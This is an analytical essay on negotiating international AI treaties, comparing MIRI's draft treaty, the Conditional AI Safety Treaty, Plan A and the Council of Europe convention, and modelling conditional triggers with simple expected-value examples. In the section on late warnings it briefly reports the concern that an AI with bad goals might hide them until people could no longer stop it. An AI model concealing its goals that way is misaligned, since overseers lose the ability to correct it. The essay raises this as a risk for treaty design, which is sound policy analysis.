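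Some dangers don't depend on the least careful developer. A government that stops its police from using AI for mass surveillance protects its own citizens whatever its neighbours do. Governments can also prepare for some attacks, for example by repairing weaknesses in power grids. Scher and colleagues reply that defences may come too late, and that some attacks, perhaps with engineered diseases, may be much cheaper to carry out than to stop.

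### Which duties can stand alone?

Whether negotiators can safely make a duty optional depends on what it does when only some states accept it.

| Duty | Effect if only some capable states accept it |
|---|---|
| Telling other governments about AI accidents | Members still learn from one another |
| Shared terms and testing methods | Members can still use one another's results |
| Warning a rival before a large training run | Two states are enough |
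| Security rules for AI companies | Members' models are harder to steal, but thieves can try elsewhere |
| Limits on training | Developers outside the limits catch up |
| Tracking AI chips | Untracked chips can go to hidden projects |
| Limits on research | Researchers can move, and others can use what they find |

Governments and researchers have already tried some of the duties near the top. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that British and American government institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. The two have also published reports on AI terminology, which is modest but useful work because two governments can hardly limit "training"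 if they define it differently.

A state that finds a limit on training too strong can accept these duties at little cost. They offer less to a state that fears superintelligence, except as a way to build support for more. Scholefield and colleagues recommend accident reports partly because people may act only on evidence of concrete harm. (A sceptic might welcome the same reports in the belief that they will show very little harm.)

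Access to chips, models or income from AI is different because it works as an inducement only if countries must accept limits to get it. Suppose a country without leading AI companies values access at 5 and loses 2 by accepting limits on its own development. It will join a package of both for a gain of 3. If the two are in separate parts, it will join only the part on access, and the countries that provide the access will get no restraint in return.

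The country also has to believe that the access will last. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the difficulty of keeping benefit-sharing promises enforced among the main obstacles to AI agreements. A poorer country would give up its own AI development at the start and receive most of the benefits later, when it had less to bargain with. African governments have a similar worry about vaccines in the pandemic talks. The article proposes that states use AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that would breach a named treaty. Such agents might make some promises more believable, though a government would still have to show that it had no agents without this restriction.

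### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, lets each party choose how to deal with private companies and does not require any party to cover defence or national security.

These options helped attract a varied membership. The first signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union (Eunews, 2024), and in June 2026 Albania became the 21st signatory (Council of Europe, 2026). Ukraine used the option on companies when it signed in May 2025, declaring that it would take "other appropriate measures" for private entities (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

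Ratification has been slower. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, but it does not count towards the three because it is not a member state. Canada, Japan, Israel, Iceland and Georgia were among the signatories that had not ratified by mid-2026.

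The convention accommodates those who find it too strong by giving governments a choice about how to treat companies and leaving them free in military matters. It offers those who find it too weak binding duties for public authorities, but no limit on how powerful an AI system may be. This is a reasonable exchange for human rights, because a government that uses AI fairly protects its own residents even if other parties choose the lighter option for companies. In a treaty against superintelligence, the same terms could exempt the companies that build the most advanced systems and any military project to build superintelligence.

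### Three proposals for stricter limits

Governments have not negotiated a treaty that limits how powerful AI systems may become, but researchers have proposed several.

| Proposal | What it would limit | When the limit would begin | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft (November 2025) | Large training runs and some research | Once the treaty takes effect | The United States and China together |
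| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Models that government testers find too risky | When the testers find the risk | Government testing institutes |
| Plan A (2026) | Rapid automated AI research, and ability above a rising ceiling | Once the deal takes effect | Mainly the United States and China, by bargaining |

MIRI's draft is the strictest of the three. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could not easily reach the limit.

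By 2025, about 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed limit. Companies could keep using existing models and developing narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful abilities and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry.

One proposal would start small to win over reluctant governments. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would begin to track chips at home. They would then warn each other of major training runs, test inspection methods together, and only later accept binding limits. A sceptical government could join the early phases without giving up much, but it would know that they were meant to lead to binding limits, and might refuse for that reason. In the two-period example,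 the reluctant state refused a weak text once it thought there was a 40% chance that the text would be strengthened.

The draft is much harder on countries that stay out. Members would deny them chips, could block imports of their AI services, and as a last resort could use cyber or military force against a facility trying to build superintelligence. Countries that joined would get supervised access to computing power, and MIRI expects the United States and China to pay much of the early cost of monitoring. These measures would make staying out less attractive for most countries, but they would do little to persuade the United States or China, because the threats are credible only if both join.

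The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, would require less at the start. A company could train a model above a computing threshold only if it accepted audits, including tests by government AI safety institutes. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause the model's development. Sceptics who expect models to pass would be agreeing mainly to audits, and worried states would get a pause if their fears proved correct.

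The wording leaves open whether a developer must stop when the institutes are unsure about a model's risk. The institutes should be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", which suggests that the developer must stop. But governments must act if the institutes "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk", which suggests that the developer may continue. The institutes would often be unsure, since the British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A worried state would want development to stop in such cases, while a sceptical state would want it to continue.

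### Plan A and its critics

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a year-by-year story of what governments should do. *AI 2040*, the group's post introducing the plan, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. They locate an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan. Both countries then raise a ceiling on AI ability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on safety.

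*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises Daniel Kokotajlo's case for a plan by the group he leads. The plan promises "too strong" objectors enormous growth, and says the world economy might double every year even during the slowdown. It offers worried states a pause that can continue indefinitely if the safety problems remain unsolved. If the deal broke down, each side could also destroy the other's new data centres, so that neither could use them to race ahead. The group gives something like this plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

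Critics have attacked Plan A as both too weak and too strong. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post wrote that regulating research while letting it continue "fails to lower extinction risk much", and wanted a ban on new models. Earlier in the exchange, one of the plan's authors had been open to stricter limits on sharing research if the political will appeared and there was a way to reduce the downsides. By contrast, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that governments with physical access to AI computing could read almost everything people ask AI to do.

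In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman identifies a conflict between the two governments the plan most needs. The plan attracts China by offering access to American methods and time for Chinese companies to catch up, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Changes that made the text more acceptable to one government would therefore make it less acceptable to the other, as happened with opposing groups in the US Senate in 1920.

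### A duty that may never begin

A conditional commitment can sometimes avoid this kind of trade-off. David Lax and James Sebenius, the Harvard negotiation scholar who studied the law of the sea talks, explained the idea in the 1980s. Two sides that disagree about the future can still make a deal by agreeing on what each will do if a defined event occurs. Both may accept because each trusts its own forecast.

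Suppose a sceptical state values a strict limit on AI development at −10 and the rest of an agreement at 1. If the limit began immediately, joining would be worth 1 − 10 = −9 to the state, and it would refuse. Now suppose the limit begins only if AI systems show a defined dangerous ability, and the state gives this a 5% chance. The limit's expected value is then 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, so joining is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the state.

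A worried state gives the same event a 60% chance. If it values the limit at 10 when the limit applies, and the rest of the agreement at 1, joining is worth 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7. It should accept unless it expects to do better by holding out. The agreement brings the sceptic in without weakening the limit.

A conditional treaty is easier to sign than to keep, because if the event happens, the sceptic owes 10 and has a strong reason to leave. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must help dismantle its ability to build superintelligence. The state would remain subject to sanctions and other enforcement after it left. A conditional treaty would need similar terms, because a state free to leave could avoid most of what it had promised.

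The agreement would also need some duties that begin at once. Inspectors could not enforce a limit if they did not know where the chips were, and Scher and colleagues warn that chips will become harder to trace as they spread. The sceptic would therefore have to accept tracking and monitoring equipment before it believed they were needed. Governments may object to the inspectors more than to the cost of the equipment. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate of single-digit billions of dollars for the first equipment, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

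### Who declares the event?

In the example so far, everyone would recognise the event. In practice somebody has to declare that it has happened, and a state may think a declaration much more or less likely than the danger itself. Suppose a panel of experts decides, but any large power can block its decision. The sceptic thinks the experts are alarmists and puts the chance of a declaration at 40%. The worried state thinks a rival will block the declaration and puts the chance at 10%. Suppose also that the worried state values holding out at 3.

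| State and trigger | Chance that the limit begins | Value of joining | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, clear trigger | 5% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sceptic, disputed panel | 40% | −3 | 0 |
| Worried state, clear trigger | 60% | 7 | 3 |
| Worried state, disputed panel | 10% | 2 | 3 |

Both sides accept the treaty with the clear trigger and refuse it with the panel, although the limit and their beliefs about the danger are the same in either case. A badly designed trigger can thus create the opposition from both sides that it was meant to prevent.

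*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar complaint about Plan A. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether a country has launched its missiles. In a reply to Kokotajlo, the critic writes that with AI, governments would depend on experts who are known for disagreeing. In Plan A's own story, the American and Chinese presidents settle a 2031 dispute over a Chinese company's new training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. Kokotajlo answered that even a loose arrangement would be better than none, and that the group would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one.

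Tests of AI models could provide a clearer trigger, but the results are often hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model failing a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous, because a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince officials, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help. Governments that agreed on such a trial in advance would have less to argue about afterwards, though they would still have to find a safe way to run it.

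### Warnings that come too late

Even a clear trigger is useless if it comes after the harm. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that an AI system with bad goals might realize that people would stop it if they knew, and so hide those goals until it no longer needed to. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as further training, which takes more invasive measures.

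In the example, let s be the share of dangerous cases in which the warning comes in time. Joining is worth 1 + 6s to the worried state, which is more than 3 only if s is above one third. A state that expects more than two thirds of warnings to come too late should refuse to join even if the agreement has a clear trigger.

Negotiators could choose an earlier event as the trigger, such as AI systems taking over most AI research, but the earlier the warning, the harder it is to get a sceptic to agree, because the sceptic may find the event likely without finding it dangerous. The sceptic gains only 1 from the rest of the agreement, so it accepts a trigger only if it thinks the chance of the event is below 10%. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If the sceptic gave that event even a 50% chance, its expected loss would be 5, and it would refuse.

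### When the disagreement is about interests

A conditional duty works because states disagree about what will happen, so it doesn't help two states that share a forecast but want different results. Suppose the United States and China both give the triggering event a 60% chance, and the resulting limit would preserve an American lead. China might refuse the deal however carefully negotiators defined the event. If the deal let China catch up instead, the United States might refuse. These are Friedman's two objections, and he notes that a shared fear of losing control of AI would not settle them.

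The bargaining also depends on who is ahead. Kokotajlo thinks the country that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, and concedes that Plan A's argument that China would agree is weaker if China catches up. The critical review estimated in 2026 that American models led by about eight months, and doubted that China would accept such an intrusive treaty to escape a decline it did not expect.

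Yet the two governments may want different things from AI, so a trade could be possible. Chan (2026), a researcher at Brookings, told a US congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI across the economy and were not aiming for human-level general AI. If that is right, China might have little objection to a limit on the most powerful systems, even if it began at once. It would object far more to losing the chips it needs for factories and services. Better terms on ordinary chips might then do more to win Chinese agreement than any trigger.

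### Tiers without a privileged class

Many proposals set tiers by computing power instead of by country, so that the same obligations apply to the same training run everywhere. The proposed thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues list range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

A rule that applies equally to every country can still favour the countries that acted first. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep using models they trained before the limit, but nobody else could train one on that scale. Countries without such models could make the same complaint India makes about the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date. Plan A would partly address this complaint by gradually raising its ceiling on ability, which would let companies in other countries catch up. But ability is harder to measure than computing power, and a small change in how testers word a question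 can alter the result.

Voting rules may cause as much resentment as thresholds. In MIRI's November 2025 draft, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, decides by unanimity. Plan A gives the remaining countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but *Introducing Plan A* describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Neither arrangement gives a country such as India or Brazil much say over rules that would bind it.

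MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied a book, gives other countries more power. Its council has 15 members with one vote each. Ten seats rotate among the world's regions, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five. A majority can approve most decisions. This council would be easier to defend as fair, but the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted on a technology they lead. The two-member council avoids this by giving each of them a veto.

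### Reviews and the pace of progress

Ordinary review clauses also look too slow for AI. MIRI's draft provides for a review conference every three years. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, a fixed limit will permit training that is effectively 27 times larger by the time the conference meets. With annual reviews, the increase between reviews would be threefold, and with reviews every two months, about 20%. Some researchers have proposed intervals that short. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, a design for AI models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

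The draft therefore lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either the United States or China could end it by withholding consent. In the earlier version, MIRI's *Article XIV* lets a majority of the 15-member council change technical definitions, although amendments to the treaty itself need every member's acceptance. The later draft gives the United States and China more reason to join, but it provides less assurance that the limits will keep up with the technology.

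The treaty could lower the threshold to a third of its previous level each year unless both governments voted to stop it, so the cut would go ahead if they disagreed. The Montreal Protocol made its second cut automatic in much the same way. A worried state should like this, but a sceptical state might refuse to sign because the limits would tighten even if the danger never appeared.

Sceptics will also want to know how the limits could end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them after researchers have spent years building a record of solving safety problems, but leave the details open. *Introducing Plan A* argues for moving faster, because arms control agreements tend to collapse and a rival could use hidden chips to build dangerous AI over a decade or more. A treaty designed to finish its work in ten or twenty years might attract governments that would refuse an open-ended halt, but it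 would also give them a date to wait for.

### Would a weak treaty be worse than none?

Some of the people most worried about AI would reject many of these compromises. In the notes to its earlier draft, MIRI advises against first steps that merely keep open the option of stopping AI development later. It thinks the situation is already out of control and may not become much clearer before it is too late. The November draft includes smaller steps, but as a way to reach the full treaty.

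MIRI also argues that a treaty with too few members could do harm, because careful members would slow down while reckless developers continued, making the reckless more likely to build superintelligence first. This is a serious objection to a training limit that only willing states accept. It does not apply to accident reports or a secure line between officials, because these would not slow development. A worried state could still fear that such measures would let governments claim they had dealt with the problem.

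Time pressure makes the choice harder but doesn't settle it. If superintelligence may be only a few years away, negotiators may have no time either to strengthen a weak treaty or to win a strong one by holding out, so both r and p fall in the two-period example. Refusal makes sense only if the state still has a fair chance of getting the strong treaty before it is needed.

Other supporters of a treaty say governments can settle most of the details later. In trade talks, governments commonly start with a shared aim and discover each other's limits as they bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1946 that they wanted to prevent the use of nuclear weapons, but could not agree on how. Over the following decades, governments wrote separate treaties on testing, the spread of the weapons and the number of missiles. On this view, nobody can yet know that China or the United States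 would never accept limits on AI, because neither has had to say what it would want in return.

The argument is right about many details. For example, a computing threshold will need frequent changes whatever number negotiators choose at first. But governments do not yet share an aim on advanced AI as clear as avoiding nuclear war, and they may not have decades. Governments cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they finish its annex, which shows the risk of postponing a central bargain. If two governments let each other destroy their data centres, as in Plan A, they would want to know beforehand who could order an attack and on what evidence.
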